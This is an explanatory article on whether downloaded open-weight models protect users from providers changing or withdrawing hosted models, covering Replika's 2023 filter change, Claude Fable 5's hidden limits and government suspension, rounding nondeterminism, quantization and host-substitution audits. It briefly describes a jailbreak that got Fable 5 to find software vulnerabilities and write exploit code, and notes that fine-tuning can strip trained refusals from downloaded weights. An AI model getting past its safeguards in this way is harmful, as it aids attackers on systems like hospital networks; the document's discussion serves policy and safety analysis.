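# Open model weights as protection against behavior changes by AI providers

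## The argument for keeping a copy, and the terms it uses

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose *weights*, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. Most people instead use a model that runs on a company's servers, and the company can change it or switch it off. Some supporters of open weights regard a downloaded copy as protection against such decisions. Critics answer that this protection also prevents the model's maker from correcting any harmful behavior in the copy.

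Suppose that two novelists use AI models to comment on their drafts. The first uses a model through a company's website. Over a year she has learned that it leaves her dialect spellings alone and comments bluntly when a chapter drags. One night the company replaces it with a newer model without asking her. The website looks the same the next morning, but the comments are gentle and every dialect spelling is corrected. She has no way to return to the old model. The second novelist runs a downloaded model on his laptop, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running on his own laptop in early November. Even if Alibaba publishes a successor, the model on the novelist's laptop stays the same until he installs a different one.

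### Weights, and how a model runs

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of small processing units joined by connections, and its weights are the strengths of those connections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe how developers set them. During training the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and when its output is wrong an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For a leading model, the main round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and development as a whole costs hundreds of millions of dollars. When training ends, the weights are a long list of numbers. The "27B" in the name of the novelist's model means that it has 27 billion of them. They are stored in a set of files that people can copy like any others. Willison (2025), for example,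 keeps a couple of favorite models on a USB stick in case civilization collapses.

Running the model means putting text in and calculating with those numbers. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and passes them through the network. The network's *architecture*, the plan of its layers and connections, settles how the numbers combine. Out comes a probability for every token that might come next:

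P(next token | text so far; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. None of this alters θ, so a million conversations leave the files as they were. The software usually picks partly at random, though, and the same question can therefore get two different answers from a model that has not changed at all.

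Developers usually change a trained model's behavior by changing its weights, θ. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, and it takes far less computing power than the initial training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also reward a model during training for answers that people rate well, and this stage produces much of what users experience as the model's manner. A *holder*, meaning a person or organization with its own copy of the weights, can also fine-tune the model. This produces a second set of weights, and the holder can keep the original set on disk.

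*Safeguards* are measures meant to stop a model from doing harm. Developers build some into the weights by fine-tuning the model to refuse requests such as help making a weapon. Outside the model, they can filter out dangerous questions and answers and monitor accounts for abuse. A company that runs its own model can use all of these safeguards. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals, which more fine-tuning can remove, but has no filters unless they choose to run them.

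Commercial products add more to a model than safeguards. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other components. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, also point to the system prompt, a set of often hidden instructions that the company places before the user's text. A company can therefore change what its users see without changing the weights, and a copy of the weights doesn't include the rest of the product.

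### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

A *hosted model* is one that users can reach only through someone else's servers. Its *provider* is the company that develops it and controls the official service. Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of access to a model, from none to fully open. Several count as hosted: a chat application, an interface that lets other programs send requests, and an interface that lets customers have the provider fine-tune the model. In each case the provider keeps the weights θ.

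The provider of an open-weight model releases its weights, θ, which are not usable on their own. For research purposes, Michaelov and colleagues define "open-weight" strictly. They require the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

Companies often call such releases "open source", though most do not fully meet that description. A fully open-source model comes with its training data and training code, under a license that lets people use, modify and share it for any purpose. Meta's Llama models, for instance, came without training code and under a restrictive license. Gary Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, likens an open-weight release to a cake without the recipe, since people can add icing but cannot change what went into the batter. *Project Greenhouse*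 (2026), which argues for fully open models, notes that an organization building on someone else's weights can keep using its version and train it further, but cannot rebuild the model from a different mix of data. If the developer stops publishing suitable new versions, the organization may have reached a dead end.

The argument for keeping a copy requires only open weights. A novelist who runs a model on his laptop wants to keep using the old version, so having nothing beyond the weights is no great loss to him.

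This protection requires a copy of the weights, however. A hosted model can become an open-weight one. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. But many people use open-weight models through *third-party hosts*, companies other than the developer that run the model for customers. These customers depend on the host's servers much as the first novelist depends on her provider's. They can become holders by downloading the weights, but until they do, the host decides what they get.

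### The argument in five premises

1. A provider can alter a hosted model, or withdraw it, without its users' consent.
2. A model's weights, together with its architecture, fix its behavior.
3. A holder can go on running a copy of the weights, whatever the provider later decides.
4. Nobody can take the copy back.
5. Being able to keep a tool that one has chosen, safe from other people's decisions about it, protects human agency.

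The conclusion is that releasing weights protects human agency against behavior changes by providers.

Supporters rarely state the argument this directly. The best-known recent statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24 with 235 company signatures, by Willison's count in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter presents open weights as an assurance for customers who do not want to depend on a single provider or lose the capabilities they have built up. Scientists argue that nobody can repeat an experiment if a provider alters or withdraws the model it used, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store a copy if they have the resources.

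The premises are of different kinds. The premise that providers can alter a hosted model is about their power, and it holds whether they use that power well or badly. "Without consent" means that providers don't ask users about the particular change, though users may well have accepted terms of service that allow changes in general. The premise that the weights fix the behavior is close to a mathematical truth about the formula above. If θ and the architecture stay the same, so do the probabilities for a given text, apart from small differences caused by hardware or by *quantization*, which means storing weights with fewer bits to save memory. To keep running the copy, a holder also needs things outside the formula, such as a machine, working software and a legal right to use the files.

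The last premise is a judgment of value, and a person could accept the other four and still reject it.

### The counterargument

Suppose the downloaded model has a worse trait than bluntness. It gives competent help with breaking into hospital networks, and nobody noticed before the release. The provider of a hosted model can *patch* such a fault, or correct it, for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. People who want help with breaking into hospitals have good reason to keep the old one. The developer also doesn't know who they are because, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody can centrally observe how people use, adapt or pass on weights they have downloaded. A *recall*, which would take the model out of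 use everywhere, is impossible because the developer has no control over downloaded copies, and this is also why the novelist's copy is safe.

The two sides share most of their premises but draw different conclusions from them. In their letter, Microsoft and its co-signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, wrote in reply that nobody can withdraw weights after release. He also agreed with the letter that open weights give customers greater control.

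The difference is partly in who has to live with the model's faults. The novelist who keeps an old model puts up with its faults himself, and he can delete it when he has had enough. The hospital's patients never downloaded the model, and they had no say in its release or in a stranger's decision to keep the faulty version. The argument for keeping a copy starts from a similar complaint, that users had no say when a provider changed their model.

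None of this shows that developers should withhold all weights. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and some models may never need to be recalled. But the counterargument makes decisions before release much more important, because that is the last time anyone can decide for every copy at once. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with the degree of openness depending on demonstrated safety and the risks in context.

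### Irrevocable and irreversible

"Nobody can take the copy back" combines two claims. A grant is *irrevocable* if the party that made it cannot take it back. A step is *irreversible* if no one can undo it, as when a house is burned down. A woman who makes her grandson an irrevocable gift of a house cannot reclaim it, but the gift is not irreversible, because he can return the house and a court can seize it for his debts.

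The novelist with the laptop needs only the weaker claim, because he fears a decision by the developer. Even if a court could delete every copy of a model after a catastrophe, he would still be protected from a change in a product manager's preferences. The counterargument depends on the stronger claim that the developer, the courts and the holders could not retrieve every copy even if they all wanted to. Bengio and colleagues call releases irreversible in this sense. Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers publish models, can take the files down, which hinders casual users, but determined users can still find copies on other sites or on private disks.

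In principle, someone could design a grant that the provider cannot revoke but some other body can reverse. Freely downloadable files don't work that way, because once people have copied them, neither the developer nor anyone else can recall every copy. The release as a whole is therefore irreversible, but some of its effects can be undone. Each holder can delete their copy, and the hospital can restore its network and fix the vulnerability that let the attackers in.

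### Whose agency

*Human agency*, in the last premise, means people's ability, individually and together, to decide and act on their own judgment and to correct what they have decided. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines human autonomy as a person's effective capacity to form and act on their own beliefs, values and goals, free from undue outside influence and with meaningful options to choose from. Collective autonomy is the same capacity in a group. The glossary also defines control over a system as the ability to influence its behavior in a desired way, which includes halting it.

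By that definition, the second novelist has more control over his tool than the first has over hers, because he can adjust it, stop it or leave it as it is.

Open weights make a model harder for a society to control. If a legislature decides that a hosted model does more harm than good, it can stop the model with one order to one company. In June 2026, a US order barring foreign nationals led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, June 12, 2026). The government relented on June 30. A downloaded copy would have protected customers from this loss of access, but anyone who thinks a public authority should be able to halt a dangerous model and later change its mind would see the episode as evidence that such control works. A similar order about an open-weight model would have to reach every holder, and nobody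 has a list of them.

Some supporters deny that the two kinds of agency conflict. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that people with their own powerful AI will check one another, as well as companies and governments. On that view, a society corrects its mistakes by spreading power widely, and concentrating the power to halt a model would weaken that correction. Amodei doubts that this works everywhere. He fears that in biology, capable models could help attackers make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defense would take years even in the best case.

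## How a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model

The first novelist's provider changed her comments by replacing the model, but it could have changed them in other ways. Her chapter passes through the provider's software before it reaches a model, and so does the answer before it reaches her. The provider can therefore add instructions, choose which model processes the chapter, and decide whether to show her the answer.

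### Where a provider can act

| What changes | What the provider does | Can users notice? | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Puts a new or further-trained model behind the same name | Often, from the answers, but not what caused the difference | Yes, if it has kept the old weights |
| System prompt | Edits the instructions that precede the user's text | Only from the answers, if the prompt is hidden | Yes, by restoring the old text |
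| Filters | Blocks more or fewer questions and answers | Yes, if the service announces a block | Yes, by resetting the filter |
| Routing | Sends some requests to another model | Reliably only if the service announces it | Yes |
| Usage rules | Limits how much people use the model, for what purpose or on what terms | Yes, once a limit affects them | Yes, for future use |
| Access for a region or group | Refuses some customers | Yes, at once | Yes, unless a law or an order forbids it |
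| Retirement | Stops offering the model | Yes | Yes, while it has the weights and can afford to run them |

Users often notice a difference without learning its cause. Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, switched existing characters to a new model called PipSqueak 2. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users complained the characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. In a chat window, a new model can look just like a new system prompt, and a few dull answers may be due to chance.

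Providers often combine filters with routing. A small model called a classifier reads each request, and the system blocks any request it flags or sends it to a different model. ChatGPT began redirecting some conversations about emotional distress this way, and users complained that it interrupted them and took them off their preferred model. The provider decides how much to tell users about such a switch. When a classifier flags a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the company's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Programs that send requests directly get a refusal with a reason, unless their developers have set up a fallback.

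Usage rules can change a service just as much. Chai, another companion app, experimented with showing users only the last 14 days of their chats, and users objected that they could no longer return to older conversations and continue them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a requirement to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect misuse spread over many requests. According to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the requirement overrode Anthropic's agreements with some customers to keep none of their data.

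The provider can reverse most of these changes quickly, but only if it is willing and still in business. Embodied, the maker of a companion robot called Moxie, shut down after a funding round collapsed.

Do and colleagues collected 30 cases, from February 2023 to May 2026, in which a company changed or ended an AI companion that people were already talking to. Eleven were withdrawals, eight of a whole service and three of a single character or model. In seven cases the company reduced how much people could talk or how much of their history they could see, and in five it narrowed what they could talk about. In four it changed the underlying model. In two it removed an app from Apple's devices but left another way to use the service, and in one it removed a feature.

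The list cannot be used to estimate how often providers change their models. The search was not exhaustive, and apart from withdrawals and complete losses of access, it included only changes that users had visibly objected to. It would therefore have missed an edit to a system prompt that nobody noticed.

Safety or regulation was a reason in 15 cases, commercial or organizational trouble in 11, and product development in five, with one case counted under two of these reasons. Some of the pressure came from other companies. Copyright claims led Character.AI to remove certain characters, and Janitor AI lost its connection to a model because of the supplier's terms. A user may therefore depend on several companies, including some she has never heard of.

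### Replika's change of February 2023

Replika is an app from the company Luka in which people design an avatar and chat with it. Many users' chats had become sexual. Travis Butterworth had chatted with an avatar named Lily Rose for three years and considered himself married to it. In early February 2023 it began to rebuff him, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), a Reuters report. Luka had not warned users of the change. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, later said that Replika no longer allowed adult content.

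Vice reported that Luka had changed the app's filters. According to The Decoder, some users found that the filters also caught non-erotic talk about their relationships.

Do and colleagues classify the removal as a response to regulatory or legal pressure. Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the risk to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and threatened a fine of up to €20 million. The order covered only users in Italy, but Butterworth, in Colorado, also lost the feature.

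The change was sudden and came from outside the relationships, which gave researchers a natural experiment. In *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues compared the topics and emotions in Reddit posts from before and after the update. The daily share of posts expressing fear, sadness, disgust or anger rose significantly and stayed higher for close to a month, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on such relationships. The researchers also surveyed users shortly after the update and found that the more strongly people felt their companion's identity had changed, the more they mourned and the worse their mental health and well-being were.

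Some Replika users felt that they had lost their companion, even though the service never stopped and they kept their accounts and avatars. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, distinguishes whether a system still works from whether its user still experiences it as the same particular agent.

The survey does not establish the direction of cause, since someone who is already distressed may be quicker to decide that a companion has become a stranger. People who post on Reddit are also unlikely to be typical users. Do and colleagues could not remove this sampling problem, but they did control for general trends. They gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 companion communities, around 19 of their 30 events, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They scored every post for signs of grief, loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and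 suicidal thoughts. Their controls were three communities that the changes did not affect, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts all rose immediately after a change. On most measures the rise was larger where the company had removed or severely restricted whatever people used to keep the relationship going. These are averages of what communities wrote over two weeks, so they do not show how many individuals came to lasting harm.

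The month after the removal, Luka partly reversed it by letting customers who had signed up before February 1, 2023 switch back to the earlier version, according to Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Newer customers did not get the option. TweakTown's *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back* quotes Kuyda as writing that the only way to make up for some users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Protest clearly had some effect here, but Butterworth could only ask for the old version, which Luka was able to restore because it still had it.

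### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Butterworth knew that something had changed, but Anthropic planned a restriction for Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, that affected users would not see. The model would give less useful answers to requests that appeared to be about developing frontier language models, meaning the most capable ones. Examples included building the systems that train such models and designing chips for them.

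Willison (2026) preserved the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. It named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that the software adds to the network's intermediate results, pushing its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaves the rest alone.

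In the formula P(next token | text so far; θ), the first method changes the text so far, the second changes the calculation and the third changes θ. A provider can apply any of them to selected requests and use the ordinary model for the rest.

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one in a thousand organizations.

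The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile" (Understanding AI, *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Critics felt that a tool should either do what users ask or tell them that it won't (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology met that standard because they switched users to a weaker model and notified them.

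The small percentage was also less reassuring than it looked, because hidden limits make answers on the subject less trustworthy even for people whose requests never trigger them. An engineer who gets a poor answer about chip design, for example, cannot tell whether the question was too hard for the model or a hidden limit made the answer worse.

Anthropic changed course within two days. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In an explanation that Willison quotes, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Secrecy also benefited many users, since a narrower filter blocks less legitimate work. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that users should be able to see which safeguards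 are in place and why.

From then on, requests that the classifier flagged went visibly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies the model, records the switch in a list of changes dated June 11. The restriction on frontier development remained, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. The protest was possible only because Anthropic had disclosed the plan, on page 13 of a 319-page document. Without that disclosure, customers would have received the same degraded answers without knowing it.

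### The order of June 12

The government forced the next change to Fable 5. Its order barring foreign nationals reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and covered both Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only vetted partners could use it. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

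The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) notes that the United States had until then used these controls in AI mainly against chips and other hardware. Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

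The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, because it unlocked one kind of behavior and not the model's full hacking ability. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are correct, turning off Fable 5 did little to hinder an attacker who knew of the technique. But the government also had a more general reason for concern. The Next Web reported that testers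 at the UK's AI Security Institute had produced a partial jailbreak within hours. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

The company did not deny that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it objected to how this government had acted. It asked for a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry.

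The dispute over procedure did not change which models customers could use. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a company with Fable 5 built into its software might have its service interrupted even if it employed no foreigners. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could switch to Opus 4.8. The firm warned them to check first whether contracts, validation procedures or regulations required a new review of the replacement.

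On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline. The Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry security standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

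Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that within days some users reported that the model was refusing basic biology questions and handling fewer coding tasks. Subscribers could also use only half of their weekly allowance on it, at least at first.

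Anthropic had chosen to impose the hidden limits, whereas here it was obeying an order. This difference matters for deciding whom to blame, but it is not clear-cut, because a provider's own systems and caution partly determine how many customers an order affects beyond those it covers. The government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners, and Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Luka, too, went further than the Italian order required.

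### Corrections use the same controls

A provider also needs these controls to fix problems in a hosted model. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the underlying model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It addressed this largely by editing the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, and left correcting the weights to future models.

Repairs can also loosen a restriction. During the summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it to block fewer harmless questions. On September 1 it released Fable 5.1, with further adjustments to its safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. If a customer could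 have frozen the Fable 5 service as it stood on June 9, she would have escaped the June 12 shutdown but kept the hidden limits.

People can disagree about whether a particular change is a repair. After a 14-year-old user's suicide, and under intense legal and regulatory pressure, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. The company presented this as a safety measure, and some users found the loss of access highly distressing. It was able to act without their consent, but a rule that protects teenagers from a companion they are attached to would be of little use if each teenager could decline it.

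## What a copy of the weights keeps the same

The provider can't change the model on the novelist's laptop, but the comments it gives him can still change. If he updates the program that runs the model, or deletes an instruction he had forgotten about, the tone may be different even though the weights are the same. Weights and architecture therefore don't fully determine a model's behavior, because its answers also depend on several other things that anyone keeping a copy has to save.

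### What goes into an answer

The earlier formula gave the probability of the next token from the text so far and the weights θ. A fuller version for a whole answer is:

answer ~ P(answer | T(s, c, r); q(θ), τ, e)

"~" means "is a random draw from". T is the *template*, the set of rules for joining the system prompt s, the conversation c and any tool descriptions and results r into one text, with markers that show who is speaking. q(θ) is the weights at the precision the holder stores them in, τ is the sampling settings, and e is the software and chips that do the calculation.

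The main sampling setting is the *temperature*. The network gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

If one word scores two points higher than another, the software picks it about seven times as often at temperature 1 and about 55 times as often at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 it always picks the word with the highest score. The same weights can therefore produce varied or predictable comments, depending on the temperature.

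| Ingredient | What it does | Can a holder save it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the scores | Yes |
| Tokenizer and template | Turn the conversation into the model's input | Yes, usually from the same download |
| System prompt | Instructs the model before the user's text | Yes, unless a provider keeps it hidden |
| Sampling settings | Govern how the software picks words | Yes, they are a few numbers |
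| Precision | Sets how coarsely the files store the weights | Yes, by keeping the exact file |
| Inference software | Carries out the calculation | Yes, by keeping the version in use |
| Chips | Affect rounding | Only by keeping the machine or one like it |
| Attached tools | Supply search results, calculations and so on | A calculator program, yes; the live web, no |

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises anyone reporting a result to record the exact revision of the files, the template, the software version and whether the model reasons at length by default. The model's name doesn't specify most of these details. For a quantized file, the record should also include the original model and the version of the quantization program.

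Hidden system prompts are harder to save, and they can be long. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked Grok 4.7 "What is today's date?" through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. He was billed for 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Either OpenRouter or Grok's developer had added more than 1,200 tokens that he could not see. Someone who obtained Grok's weights without that text could not expect the same answers.

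### How rounding can change a word

Even if a holder saves everything in the table and sets the temperature to 0, which removes chance from word selection, two runs can still produce different text. This is because computers round as they add, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

For example, a model might be continuing "The harbor was" on a computer that keeps three significant digits, with two words nearly tied. "Quiet" scores 12.1. The score for "still" is the sum of five contributions, one of 12.0 and four of 0.04, which is exactly 12.16.

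- If one processor core adds the numbers from left to right, 12.0 + 0.04 = 12.04, which rounds to 12.0. The same thing happens with each of the other small contributions, so the total stays at 12.0 and "quiet" wins.
- If a second core adds the four small contributions separately, it gets 0.16. Then 12.0 + 0.16 = 12.16, which rounds to 12.2, and "still" wins.

One text might continue "The harbor was quiet enough to hear the gulls" and the other "The harbor was still frozen in March." Every later calculation then starts from a different text, and the two may never match again. At temperature 1, the same rounding matters much less. If "quiet" and "still" were the only two candidates, the chance of "still" would be 47.5% with one order of calculation and 52.5% with the other, and no reader would notice the difference among the ordinary random variation.

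Software changes the order of its sums mainly because the number of requests from other users varies. A server processes many requests together in a *batch*, and it divides the additions among its cores differently for small batches and large ones. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0. The laboratory asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

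When Thinking Machines rewrote the additions to follow the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it raised the time for a job from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the ordinary mode of SGLang, another program for running models, produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode produced only one.

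This guarantee covers one combination of software and hardware, and a new chip or program version may round numbers differently. If a novelist runs the model on his laptop and sends one request at a time, other users' requests can't affect his results, but he would have to keep the old laptop to be sure of getting exactly the same words. He hardly needs that for comments on a chapter, since small rounding differences don't make a blunt model gentle.

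### Quantized copies

Quantization also rounds numbers, but it rounds the weights themselves, once, before the model runs. A 16-bit weight can have 65,536 bit patterns, while a 4-bit weight can have only 16. The quantizing program typically divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own step size. With a step of 0.05, weights of 0.112 and 0.137 become 0.10 and 0.15. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the files to roughly a quarter of their size, which lets many people fit a model onto a laptop.

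The errors from quantization are the same in every run. A quantized model differs slightly from the original but is just as stable, so a novelist who likes his 4-bit version can keep it. If he loses the file and downloads another with the same name, he may get a different model.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compared two 2-bit versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, from Ollama and Unsloth, which both distribute models for home use. It tested whether each version could use rare words in its writing and whether it could define them. Ollama's version did 34% worse than its unquantized counterpart at using the words and 61% worse at defining them, while Unsloth's did 11% and 44% worse. Two bits is an extreme setting, and this was a single small model. Even at 16 bits, only 63 of 429 definitions were identical between the two distributors, so some of the difference was there before quantization.

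### Errors in the template

Much larger differences can come from a few misplaced characters. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used program for running models. In a test of 4,000 requests, many of which called for a tool such as a search function, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls, while the engineer's copy made 218.

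Three faults were responsible. vLLM dropped the setting that tells the template to add a marker opening the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting a reply. vLLM also converted empty messages into a data structure, which the template then printed as code in the middle of the conversation. And when the model labeled a tool call in a slightly unusual way, the software discarded the whole call.

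Moonshot corrected the template files that accompany the weights, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Anyone who had downloaded the model earlier and never updated it still had the faulty template. A copy can preserve mistakes outside the weights, though replacing a small text file fixes this one.

Over 300 invalid calls remained, some of them to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools included in the request. The Enforcer is not part of the weights, so anyone running their own copy has to build or find a substitute to match the official service's reliability.

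### The same weights at different hosts

When customers use a third-party host, the host controls most of what the table lists. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that a model's name isn't enough to identify what these customers get. They work for a service that routes requests among hosts, and they define a hosted service partly by its host and the time of measurement. In their records from late 2025, customers were still using older models such as Qwen2.5-72B after newer ones had come out, and some of them presumably wanted nothing to change.

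Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check a host from its answers alone. They collect answers to the same prompts from the host and from the developer's published weights, which they run themselves. For any two answers, k counts the positions at which both have the same character. They then calculate

D = average k(reference, reference) + average k(host, host) − 2 × average k(reference, host)

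If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the three averages should be equal and D should be about zero. If the host's answers resemble one another more than they resemble the reference answers, D rises. The test flags a host when D is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 *endpoints*, each a particular model at a particular host, covering four Llama models and nine companies. Eleven differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Microsoft Azure's passed them all. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the real Llama 3 8B as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Only two of the nine companies disclosed doing anything that could alter the answers. One of the two was Together AI, which Liang co-founded and whose endpoints all passed.

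A failed test doesn't prove that the host swapped or quantized the weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five small models with unchanged weights and added a system message consisting of a single space. The test from Gao and colleagues then reported a different model in three of the five cases. Such additions are common in practice. Token counts differed from those of the official template at 44% of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints that Wang and colleagues checked.

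A newer test is based on which tool a model picks when several would work equally well, such as three calendar programs, rather than on wording. In 15 trials with altered system messages, it gave one false alarm, and the older test gave ten. On nine real endpoints, it accepted seven as genuine and the older test accepted one, but nobody outside the hosts can say which verdicts were right.

However, a test that wrongly indicates changed weights can still be detecting a real change in the answers, which matters to someone worried about changes in behavior. The stricter test is therefore useful, as long as nobody treats a failed test as proof of fraud.

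For his October 2026 audit, Parikh asked 96 endpoints serving 13 open-weight models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound" and compared the replies with profiles of 94 models. Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they advertised, but 22 gave measurably different answers from other hosts of the same model. One reason was that hosts used different reasoning settings. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before almost every answer and three never did.

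One of the four mismatches was clearly a substitution. An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4, two replies out of three identified the model as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts exactly matched Gemma 4's. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. The endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter within a week. Another mismatch was consistent with the right model running with its reasoning switched off, and the other two remained unexplained.

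Developers of open-weight models have a stake in this too, because customers blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes differences between its own service and third-party hosts as widespread. Wrong sampling settings caused many of the poor results users had reported. Moonshot competes with these hosts and benefits if customers distrust them, but it also published its tests so others could repeat them. A full run is much more expensive than Parikh's $7.20 audit, because it takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight specialized chips each.

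According to EvalScope's documentation, Moonshot's tool-calling check measures agreement with its official service. That service includes extras beyond the weights, such as the Enforcer, so a host could run the published weights without error and still score below Moonshot.

### What a file hash proves

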